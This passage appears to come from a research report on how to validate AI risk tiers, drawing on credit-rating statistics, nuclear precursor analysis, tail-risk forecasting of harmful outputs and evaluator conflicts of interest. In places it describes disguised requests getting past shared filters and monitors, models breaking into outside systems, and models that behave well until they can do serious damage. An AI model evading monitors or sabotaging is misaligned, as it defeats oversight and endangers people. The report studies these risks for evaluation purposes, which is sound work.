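Skilled attackers can get more evidence from fewer trials. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of testers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by the ratio of the two failure rates, 0.1 ÷ 0.9, which divides them by nine. If the team would instead break 85% of the safe models, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.67, and a failure is only weak evidence of safety. Evaluators therefore need to try their methods on a model known to be dangerous and on one known to be acceptable. Hardly anyone reports doing this. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if it involved hundreds of prompts,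 because the testers chose each prompt in response to the last.

### Upper bounds for tiers without a single catastrophe

Banks have a similar problem with loans to governments and other banks, which almost never default. They still have to state a default probability for each credit grade, and zero is not believable. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, assume only that the grades are in the right order, then give each grade the highest default rate consistent with its record.

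A hypothetical evaluator has followed AI models in three tiers. It has observed 10 model-years (one model in use for one year) in the Low tier, 10 in the Middle tier and 5 in the High tier. No model has caused a catastrophe.

The bound for the High tier can use only that tier's own record, because the assumption puts no upper limit on its risk. Its five clean model-years give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45% a year. The Middle tier is at most as risky as the High tier. In the worst case the two are equally risky, so the evaluator can pool their records, and 15 clean model-years give a bound of 18%. By the same reasoning, the bound for the Low tier uses all 25 model-years and comes to 11%.

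These figures seem to show that the Low tier is about four times as safe as the High tier. To see where the order comes from, one can repeat the calculation with the same record and different assumptions:

| Tier | Model-years | Bound if risk rises with tier | Bound with no assumption | Bound if risk falls with tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10 | 11% | 26% | 26% |
| Middle | 10 | 18% | 26% | 14% |
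| High | 5 | 45% | 45% | 11% |

If the evaluator had its scale upside down, the method would produce bounds in the opposite order from the same record. Without an assumption about the order, the High tier has a higher bound than the others only because it has half as many model-years. The shuffling test described earlier also shows that the record contains no evidence about the order, since each tier has no catastrophes however the tiers are shuffled among the models. The Gini ratio can't be calculated either, because no model has failed.

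If the order is right, the bounds are still useful because they show how little 25 model-years without a catastrophe can rule out. Few people believe that the models in the Low tier have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, but anyone who puts the chance far below that is relying on something other than the record.

Correlation weakens the bounds further. In Pluto and Tasche's example, 800 borrowers in three grades go a year without a default, and the 95% bound for the best grade is 0.37%. The bound rises to 1.31% when they assume that borrowers tend to default together, using the lowest correlation in the international rules for company loans. In the AI example, if the 25 model-years fell into five groups of five, and the members of each group always failed or survived together, there would be only five independent observations and the bound for the Low tier would be 45%.

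The bounds also depend on the confidence level. Pluto and Tasche favour levels below 95%, since the usual method of averaging past default rates also has a fair chance of underestimating the true rate. At 50%, the three AI bounds drop to 2.7%, 4.5% and 13%. An evaluator that published only one set of bounds could therefore make its tiers look alarming or reassuring through its choice of level.

The order of the ratings can be tested only after something fails. Pluto and Tasche note that if the middle grade has two defaults and the worst grade has none, the bound on the worst grade's default rate can be lower than the middle grade's. They leave open how strong such a reversal must be to count as evidence against the ranking. They also expect their method to add little to back-testing, because the default rates that banks expect are normally well below the bounds. An evaluator would pass for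 the same reason whether it forecast a 1% or a 10% annual risk for its Low tier.

Later researchers have mostly looked for less pessimistic estimates. Dzidzevičiūtė (2012) compared several methods on Lithuanian credit data in *Estimation of Default Probability for Low Default Portfolios* and judged Pluto and Tasche's version without correlation to be among the three most appropriate. In *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, Tasche (2013) suggested a Bayesian alternative that combines the record with an initial belief about the default rate. The simplest version treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first, and n clean trials then give an estimate of 1 ÷ (n + 2). The High tier's five model-years would give 14%. This is a single figure instead of a bound, but with so few observations it depends heavily on the initial belief.

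### What European supervisors accept instead

European law exempts credit rating agencies with little quantitative evidence from the full statistical tests, but they must still show that their methods are "sensible predictors of credit worthiness". ESMA's *Guidelines on the validation and review of Credit Rating Agencies' methodologies* (2016) suggest enlarging the sample by adding data from elsewhere, testing similar kinds of borrower together, or creating hypothetical transactions. To test whether its grades are in the right order, an agency can merge grades, use a longer period or adopt a "relaxed" definition of default. ESMA also expects the agency to track moves between grades and to compare its ratings with outside measures, such as other agencies' ratings.

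Most of these techniques would help AI evaluators less than they help credit raters. Merging High with Unacceptable gives a larger group, but evaluators can then no longer test whether the distinction between the two tiers is meaningful. A longer period brings in older chatbots that may have little in common with current ones. Common Sense Media and another evaluator may agree on a product because they read the same news reports. Pooling data from several evaluators can narrow the bounds, but it can't rank the tiers if none of their records includes a catastrophe.

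Hypothetical cases have a more basic flaw, which one respondent pointed out when ESMA consulted on the guidelines. Whether a method passes depends on whether the agency invents transactions that fit it. If an AI evaluator invented disasters and checked whether its worst tier contained the models involved, the result would reflect only what the evaluator had imagined. ESMA kept the technique, but it requires agencies to document their choices and doesn't accept an unexplained subjective assessment as validation.

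The relaxed definition is the most promising of these ideas for AI. An AI evaluator could count near misses as well as actual harm, much as a credit agency might count late payments as well as defaults.

### Near misses and accident precursors

The nuclear industry has a method for this, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to count. When a pump fails or a pipe leaks, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission take that fault as given. They calculate the chance that everything else needed to damage the reactor core would also have gone wrong. If the chance is at least one in a million, they call the event an accident precursor. Adding up these chances over a year gives a rough measure of how close the industry came to an accident:

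expected accidents = sum, over all precursors, of the chance that the remaining safeguards fail

A count of near misses can rank chatbots in the wrong order if it ignores how often the last safeguard fails. Suppose chatbot A has 100 near misses a year in which it writes usable instructions for a weapon, and its last safeguard, a filter on its answers, fails once in 10,000 cases. Chatbot B has only 10 near misses a year, but its filter fails once in 100 cases. The expected number of catastrophes a year is 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B, so B is ten times as dangerous even though it has fewer near misses.

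Many nuclear plants use similar pumps and valves and have recorded their failures for decades, so analysts can estimate the chance that safeguards will fail. AI developers have no comparable record. Their safeguards may also fail together. If a filter and a monitor are built on the same language model, a disguised request that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the other. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then greatly understate the risk.

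Aviation has handled the counting problem better. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system to which American pilots and controllers report hazards. The reports reveal dangers that nobody had considered, but the number of reports depends on how willing people are to file them. Many airlines therefore also analyse flight recorder data from routine flights, which includes every unstable approach whether or not the pilot reports it, and divide the number of unstable approaches by the number of flights to get a rate.

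AI developers' logs could serve the same purpose. Anthropic produced a rate of this kind by searching its test records for break-ins, as described in the previous section. An evaluator with similar access to several developers could test whether models in worse tiers break in more often. Estimating the risk of catastrophe from these break-ins would still require judgement, since nobody knows what share of them would disable a hospital or a power grid.

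Even so, near misses can be evidence against a tier rating. If models in the High tier had no more near misses per million conversations than models in the Low tier, the evaluator would have to argue that the High tier's safeguards were worse to defend the ratings. Testers could check that claim by attacking the safeguards directly.

### Extrapolating from the worst test answers

A test can provide information about failures even if no model fails it. A language model generates its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it by sending the prompt repeatedly or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They use the ten highest values in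 a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

The forecast relies on a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one prompt in n has a higher elicitation probability. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth-worst, which represents the worst in 100, gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst gets one about once in 460. If Q is the probability of a harmful answer, −ln Q falls by a third between these two prompts, from 9.2 to 6.1. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, it will be 4.1 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2.7 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 1.7% and 6.5%. The developer would learn that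 some user will probably find a prompt that works about once in 15 attempts, even though the worst test prompt worked only about once in 460.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method based on average behaviour did so in 72%. For efficiency, they mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, not the chance of any harmful answer.

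The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the prompts used to check the forecasts came from the same source as those used to make them. A popular chatbot handles billions of requests, so a forecast based on 1,000 prompts would need to cover about a millionfold increase. People who want to misuse the chatbot will also adapt their requests to its weaknesses.

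Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection of conversations described earlier. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, and by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

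They trace such errors to two assumptions. The first is that the regularity continues beyond the test, which is false for many ordinary statistical distributions. The second is that the test includes every kind of prompt that will matter. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that always works on the model. A test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of including the trick, and if it doesn't, the ten highest scores will show no sign of the problem. Among 10 million real prompts, about 100 will use the trick. No forecasting formula can solve this problem, because the test doesn't contain the necessary information.

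Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model until forecasts from small samples are accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60, and made the worst failures less likely. A developer could do this before release, but an external evaluator can't retrain the models it rates.

Small samples of extreme results can also be misleading. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the tail index, a number that describes how quickly extreme scores thin out. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou considered meaningful. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard check of how well the curve fitted the data had not revealed the problem.

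The probability of a rare event can also be estimated in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, and generates variations on them. If 10% of prompts pass the first threshold, 10% of the variations on those pass the second, and 10% of the next set pass the third, the final event has an estimated probability of 0.1%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on commercial models without access to their internals.

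Eshra and colleagues have so far applied the method to extremely long and repetitive answers, which cost money but rarely hurt anyone. A mathematical procedure assembles the prompts from strings of words, and changing the procedure changes the results. The researchers therefore describe their probabilities as reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The probabilities could help compare models under identical conditions, but they don't show how often users will see the behaviour.

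### Experts who have been right about nearer events

When there is no relevant data, evaluators usually ask experts for probabilities, but a forecast about a very rare event is almost impossible to score. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 10% more probable under the second forecast than under the first.

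Pooling many forecasts doesn't help much. If an expert gives each of 1,000 separate events a 1 in 1,000 chance and none happens, the rule of three shows only that the average chance was below about 3 in 1,000.

The alternative is to score the experts on nearer events and give more weight to those who do well. These events should be steps towards the catastrophe so that the scores are relevant to it. An expert could forecast the chance that a model breaks into an outside system during the next year, the chance that such a break-in interrupts an essential service, and the chance that the interruption kills many people. Multiplying the three gives the chance of a catastrophe by that route. The first forecast can be scored within a year, and the second once there have been enough break-ins.

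The last step remains unscored, and it may be where experts disagree most. An expert who can tell a 20% event from a 40% event may still be unable to tell a one-in-1,000 event from a one-in-100,000 event. A good record on the early steps therefore supports an expert's view of which models are likely to take those steps, but gives much less support to their estimate of how likely the harm is.

### Whether common failures rank models on rare ones

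Someone choosing between models doesn't need to know the exact risk of each if the models are ranked correctly. A risk tier checked against everyday failures would therefore also be useful for catastrophes if the models that most often fail in small ways are also the most likely to fail disastrously.

A result from Sheahan and Carroll, whose WildChat study was described in the previous section, seems to support this. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. They then compared the results with scores from Petri, which puts models through long artificial scenarios designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other high-stakes misbehaviour. Across the 11 models that appeared in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.97, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

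Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two methods and don't choose between them. One is that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well or badly that also governs high-stakes situations, in which case tests for common failures would help predict rare ones. The other is that Petri's overall score may itself depend largely on common failures, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. Both methods would then be measuring the same everyday behavior, and their agreement would be little evidence about disasters.

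Third, the models' release dates may have produced much of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll saw similar trends over time in both sets of scores. If developers improve everything with each generation, almost any two tests will rank old and new models in the same order, even if one measures politeness and the other sabotage. It would be more informative to compare models released at about the same time, and to split Petri's score into mild and severe behaviour.

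The comparison also involves no real harm, since both sets of scores come from tests. With 10,000 replies per model, the WildChat results could easily miss a type of failure that occurs fewer than about three times in 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct check in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any tricks. For each request, they first took each model's single most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers.

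| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The broad order is the same in both columns, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to rank models on common failures. But the first column hides large differences. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look nearly equal on one attempt, when Llama gives harmful answers to five requests and Phi-4 to three, but after 10,000 attempts Llama has given harmful answers to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4. Angell and colleagues also found that the Llama model looked safer than Qwen until they had sampled about 1,000 answers per request, when the order reversed. A test of ordinary size could therefore mislead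 a parent or regulator comparing two similar models.

All these failures, however, were rare bad answers to obviously harmful requests. The study can't show whether a model that gives such answers is also more likely to sabotage its developer or help with an attack nobody has thought of. Zhou looked for pairs of models with similar average toxicity but different extremes and found no reliable example. But the comparisons failed Zhou's preliminary checks, so this is weak evidence that averages are enough.

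An evaluator could rank the same models on failures that occur once in 100 replies, once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. If the ranking keeps changing between these levels, nobody should trust it for failures that occur once in 10 million. A stable ranking would be better evidence, but it would still not account for a model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do serious damage.

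## How payment by the rated company affects ratings

A rater may know which products are more dangerous and still publish grades that are too lenient, because it depends on the companies it grades. Credit rating agencies have had this problem since about 1970, when they began charging the issuers whose bonds they rate. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the issuer chooses the rater and pays for the rating.

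### Why the agencies began to charge issuers

From 1909 until about 1970, credit rating agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors. Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that a rating is worth little to a subscriber if others can get it for nothing, and that photocopying made this easy. Investors could also work out much of what a rating contained by watching the bond's price. As markets grew, subscriptions no longer paid for enough analysts. Issuers were willing to pay because well-informed investors give better prices for their bonds. Moody's switched to this issuer-pays model in 1970 and S&P in 1974. By 2011 the model accounted for about 99% of outstanding ratings from agencies that the US regulator recognises.

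The switch also gave agencies better information, because an issuer that hires an agency shows it confidential material. Before that, agencies worked from public documents, and their grades before 1970 did no better than other measures based on the same documents. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but still don't take over the market, partly because other investors use the information without paying for it.

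AI tiers have the same funding problem. Once Common Sense Media publishes a tier, every parent can read it for free, so few have a reason to pay for one. That leaves charities, governments, large corporate buyers and the developers to fund the ratings.

### Leniency and shopping

Payment by issuers can bias ratings in two ways. The first is leniency, where an agency tries to keep a client by giving a better rating than it thinks is accurate. Agencies typically earned their fee only if the issuer used the rating. The second is shopping, where an issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion and buys only the most favorable rating.

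Shopping inflates published grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond's correct grade implies a 2% chance of default. Each agency is equally likely to rate it one grade too high (implying a 1% chance), correctly, or one grade too low (4%), and the agencies' errors are independent.

| Published grade | One agency's opinion | Best of two | Best of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too high | 33% | 56% | 70% |
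| Correct | 33% | 33% | 26% |
| Too low | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Average error, in grades | 0 | 0.44 too high | 0.67 too high |

With three agencies, the published grades of such bonds imply an average default rate of about 1.4%, but 2% of the bonds will default.

The inflation depends on how much the agencies disagree. If they all made the same error on each bond, the issuer would gain nothing by choosing among them. If their errors were two grades instead of one, the inflation would double. Ratings shopping therefore inflates ratings most where products are hard to rate. AI products probably are, since even the two trained reviewers in MIT's pilot study agreed poorly on how severe an incident was. A developer could commission three evaluators and publicise the most favourable report without anyone being dishonest.

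Whether a back-test would reveal the bias depends on which companies benefit. If an agency is equally generous to every company it rates, they default more often than its grades imply, but the grades still rank them in the right order and the Gini ratio hardly changes. If it favours only its most valuable clients, the ranking also becomes less accurate. A test of existing AI tiers against later incidents could therefore detect favouritism towards particular companies but not leniency towards the whole industry.

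### Evidence from company bonds

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. This allowed an unusually clean comparison, because both agencies graded many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging issuers too, S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared.

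S&P's grades rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise cut the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which was worth $51,000 a year to an issuer in 1974. A general change in the bond market can't explain the rise, because it would have affected Moody's grades as well. S&P also raised its grades only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

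The comparison can't show which grades were right, so what looks like bias may have another explanation. S&P may have been too harsh when it had only public documents, and issuers may have shown it good news once they became clients. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this explanation with evidence from later outcomes. After the switch, the issuer-paid agencies improved relative to investor-paid ones in how accurately and promptly they predicted defaults, and companies that they rated more optimistically later earned higher profits.

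The same question could arise about an AI evaluator. If it improves a developer's tier after spending a month inside the company, it may have seen convincing evidence of good safeguards, or it may have grown too friendly with the developer. Outsiders can't tell which from the tier alone, but a record of later incidents would help.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the corporate bond ratings of three agencies paid by bond issuers with those of Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, and concluded that neither way of paying leads to stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often, so it had fewer downgrades of several steps at once but more reversals.

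*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which is paid by the issuers it rates, with Rapid Ratings, which is paid by investors who subscribe. Rapid Ratings had the better Gini ratio and its grades reflected default risk sooner, even when the comparison accounted for Moody's preference for stable grades.

Private access may explain some of S&P's advantage over Egan-Jones. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *When Credit Ratings Predict Fraud* (2025) describes a study of 177 accounting frauds between 1999 and 2018, all at companies that both agencies had rated. The researchers began with a model that used share returns, short selling, analysts' recommendations and the price of insurance against default. They then added both agencies' ratings and found that S&P's predicted fraud earlier and more accurately than Egan-Jones's.

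Investors can also bias a rater they pay. A fund that wants to hold a risky, high-yield bond would like it to have a good grade. Bonsall, Gillette and colleagues (2023) found that Egan-Jones was more optimistic, less accurate and slower to downgrade when more of its clients held the bond. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) suggests that this bias shrinks when the rated company has sophisticated investors who examine the ratings. If schools paid for AI risk tiers, those that had already bought a chatbot might similarly prefer that it not be rated High.

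A rater paid by investors can improve other agencies' ratings. According to a research summary from CFA Institute (2014), S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in credit risk once Egan-Jones, which investors pay, started to cover the same company. By contrast, the arrival of Fitch, which issuers pay, had made the existing agencies' ratings less informative and more favorable to issuers. For AI, this suggests that a few evaluators not paid by the companies they rate could be worth having even if their own ratings are no better.

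### Large clients and mortgage bonds

The evidence of favours is stronger for mortgage bonds and similar securities, because a few large banks issued many of them. An agency that annoyed one of these banks could lose dozens of deals. At the peak of the market, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from these securities, compared with 32% from corporate bonds.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, measured how much rating business each issuer gave to Moody's, S&P and Fitch, using 1,404 deal-agency pairs from 1999 to 2011. They converted the grades in each deal into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for such grades, then adjusted for late payments on the underlying loans, the deal's reserves and differences between issuers. When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, the agency's grades were better, and the extra interest they implied was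 lower by 41% of the average. The effect was larger for complex deals, where favourable treatment is harder to detect, and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that among tranches sold in the boom years, the prices of those from large issuers had fallen about 10% more by April 2009 than the prices of similar tranches from small issuers. Investors had partly expected this. When the tranches were sold, the yield spread (the extra interest investors demanded over a benchmark rate) was about 10% higher, or roughly 0.15 percentage points, for those from large issuers. Investors also seem to have suspected issuers of shopping for the most favorable rating, since below the AAA grade they demanded more interest on tranches with a single rating than on those rated by all three agencies.

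Researchers could similarly compare later incidents among AI products in the same risk tier if they knew how much each developer paid the evaluator or how much access it gave.

The problem has persisted since 2008. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied companies whose loans become more expensive after a downgrade. Agencies were slower to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs, especially for the agencies' most profitable clients.

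*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings has probably done more harm than payment by the rated company. If a good grade lets a bank hold less capital against a bond it buys, the bank wants a generous grade as much as the seller does. An AI certificate that protected both the developer and its corporate customers from lawsuits could have the same effect.

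### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Everyone involved considered the reports unreliable, and some audits sold for less than the measurements would have cost.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of these factories at random. They paid the auditors a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, while the other factories paid theirs 24,000 on average. Independent engineers repeated a random 20%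 of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took measurements at factories under the old rules:

| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
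| Readings for all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so hiring better people does not fully explain the improvement.

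About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's use of its harshest penalties, which it rarely imposed on factories slightly over a limit but often imposed when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The trial suggests that honest reports change behaviour when someone acts on them. They might achieve much less in AI, where the Belfer Center's researchers found a specific public response to only 14% of significant findings.

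The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but they had not randomised that change. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors and engineers might have begun to collude later.

The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy for AI risk tiers. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and get roughly the right answer. A second AI evaluator could rerun a fifth of the first one's tests, which would expose invented or careless results, but this would check only the test scores. A bonus for predicting harm could be paid only after the harm occurred, or after a more common outcome was measured, such as the rate of bad replies after release.

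### How AI evaluators get money and access

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, has said it takes no money from the leading developers. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the case when it says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on developers' own tests or on evaluators that developers select, because Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute decide for themselves what to rate. The claim is closer to the truth for unreleased models, which outsiders can test only if the developer lets them.

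Personal ties also raise doubts. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the break-in at Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

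An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on that developer for access to its models. Suppose charities fund an evaluator that publishes eight reports a year on unreleased models, two for each of four developers. If one developer dislikes a report and stops inviting the evaluator, the evaluator loses a quarter of its reports and may find it harder to attract staff and win next year's grants. Retaliation would be hard to prove, because the developer hasn't broken a contract or withheld a payment. A developer can also shop for favourable results without paying, by giving early access to evaluators whose methods tend to produce them.

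Nobody seems to have measured how much relying on developers for access softens evaluators' reports. METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol was critical even though OpenAI had to approve it, so evaluators with access don't always write favorable reports. The evaluation reports that the Belfer Center's researchers collected might allow a rough test. A researcher could find models that several evaluators had tested for the same risk and check whether the evaluators with privileged access reported fewer problems. This comparison would probably understate the effect, because evaluators with better access should find more problems.

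Raters that gave up access to a company's private information would also lose useful evidence, as S&P's success in predicting fraud suggests. Common Sense Media's testers can open an account like any other user and don't need the company's goodwill, but they can't see how many conversations the product handled or how many went wrong.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such organisations, despite many questions about the field's independence. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding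 Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. Developers don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and evaluators keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
2. Each developer brings in several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to explain where they disagree with each other or with the company.
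3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Developers can remove material only through a time-limited process and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

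The second and third conditions would make shopping harder, because a developer couldn't easily publish one favourable report and hide two critical ones. But the letter still lets developers choose their evaluators and pay them a flat fee. An evaluator could comply with the ban on rewards that depend on findings and still hope that a gentle report would get it invited back. Guaranteed funding reduces this temptation, but the developer could still refuse the evaluator access to the next model.

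The letter's signatories don't ask evaluators to make forecasts or check their earlier ratings, but they do ask developers to let evaluators examine significant incidents of real-world harm. An evaluator with a senior employee's access could probably count both incidents and conversations. Some signatories, such as the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, run organisations that might do this work, so they have an interest in more of it, although the conditions would restrict them too. The conditions are voluntary, and the signatories call for someone to standardise and enforce them.

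### Licensed verifiers that developers choose

Several American bills and a pilot scheme in Connecticut would use independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that the government licenses to certify that developers meet safety outcomes. Supporters argue that specialists understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition will keep the organisations' standards up to date.

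In most versions of external verification, the developer picks and pays its verifier. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this repeats the mistake made with credit ratings, because developers will look for the most lenient verifier and verifiers will lower their standards to compete. If the certificate also protects developers from lawsuits, Weil expects them to do only what earns it.

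The usual answer is that the government can withdraw the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgement would hardly need them. This seems too strong, because a regulator with good outcome data could judge verifiers without repeating any tests, by comparing the later incidents of the developers each had passed. But there are so few leading developers that this comparison would be reliable only for fairly common harms.

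Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical products for more than a century, although manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it when it started in 1894, and that people who buy an appliance want honest tests because they are usually the ones it could hurt. A cyberattack by an AI model may hurt people who never used the model, and customers have less reason to demand protection for them.

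A verifier's concern for its reputation is another possible safeguard. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the long debate about this in finance. Reputation restrains auditors and rating agencies only if the market can later see that they failed, and often it can't. At present, the market can almost never see such failures in AI tiers.

Governments could instead do the most sensitive tests themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models and leave more routine audits to private firms under public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. The paper describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether public auditors do it better.

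How a government rewards verifiers matters too. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled a market of AI auditors and found that paying them mainly for catching unsafe companies can backfire. Suppose careful auditing costs 1 more than careless auditing, and companies behave safely whenever their auditor is careful. A careful auditor then catches nobody and loses 1. Bova et al. recommend paying auditors every time unless evidence emerges that they missed something. If the payment is 2, a careful auditor makes a profit of 1. A careless one, whose companies behave unsafely, makes an average of

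2 × (1 − d)

where d is the chance that its failure comes to light and costs it the payment. In this invented example, careful auditing is more profitable only if d is above one half. With incident records as patchy as today's, it may be far lower.

Licensing verifiers would therefore lead to penalties for wrong tiers only if the licence rules also required developers to report incidents and how much their models are used, since a licence alone doesn't produce that information.

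### A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which developer. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't pick a lenient auditor or threaten to leave a strict one. This resembles the arrangement in Gujarat.

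After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress told the financial regulator to create a similar system for credit ratings, which would assign agencies to new mortgage bonds and related products. Bush criticises the regulator for never starting it. The European Union still lets issuers pay for their ratings, but for some products it requires them to change agencies periodically or get two ratings.

Because the fee is optional, a developer that expects a bad result can opt out unless customers or regulators insist on an assigned audit. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political pressure. The Federation warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

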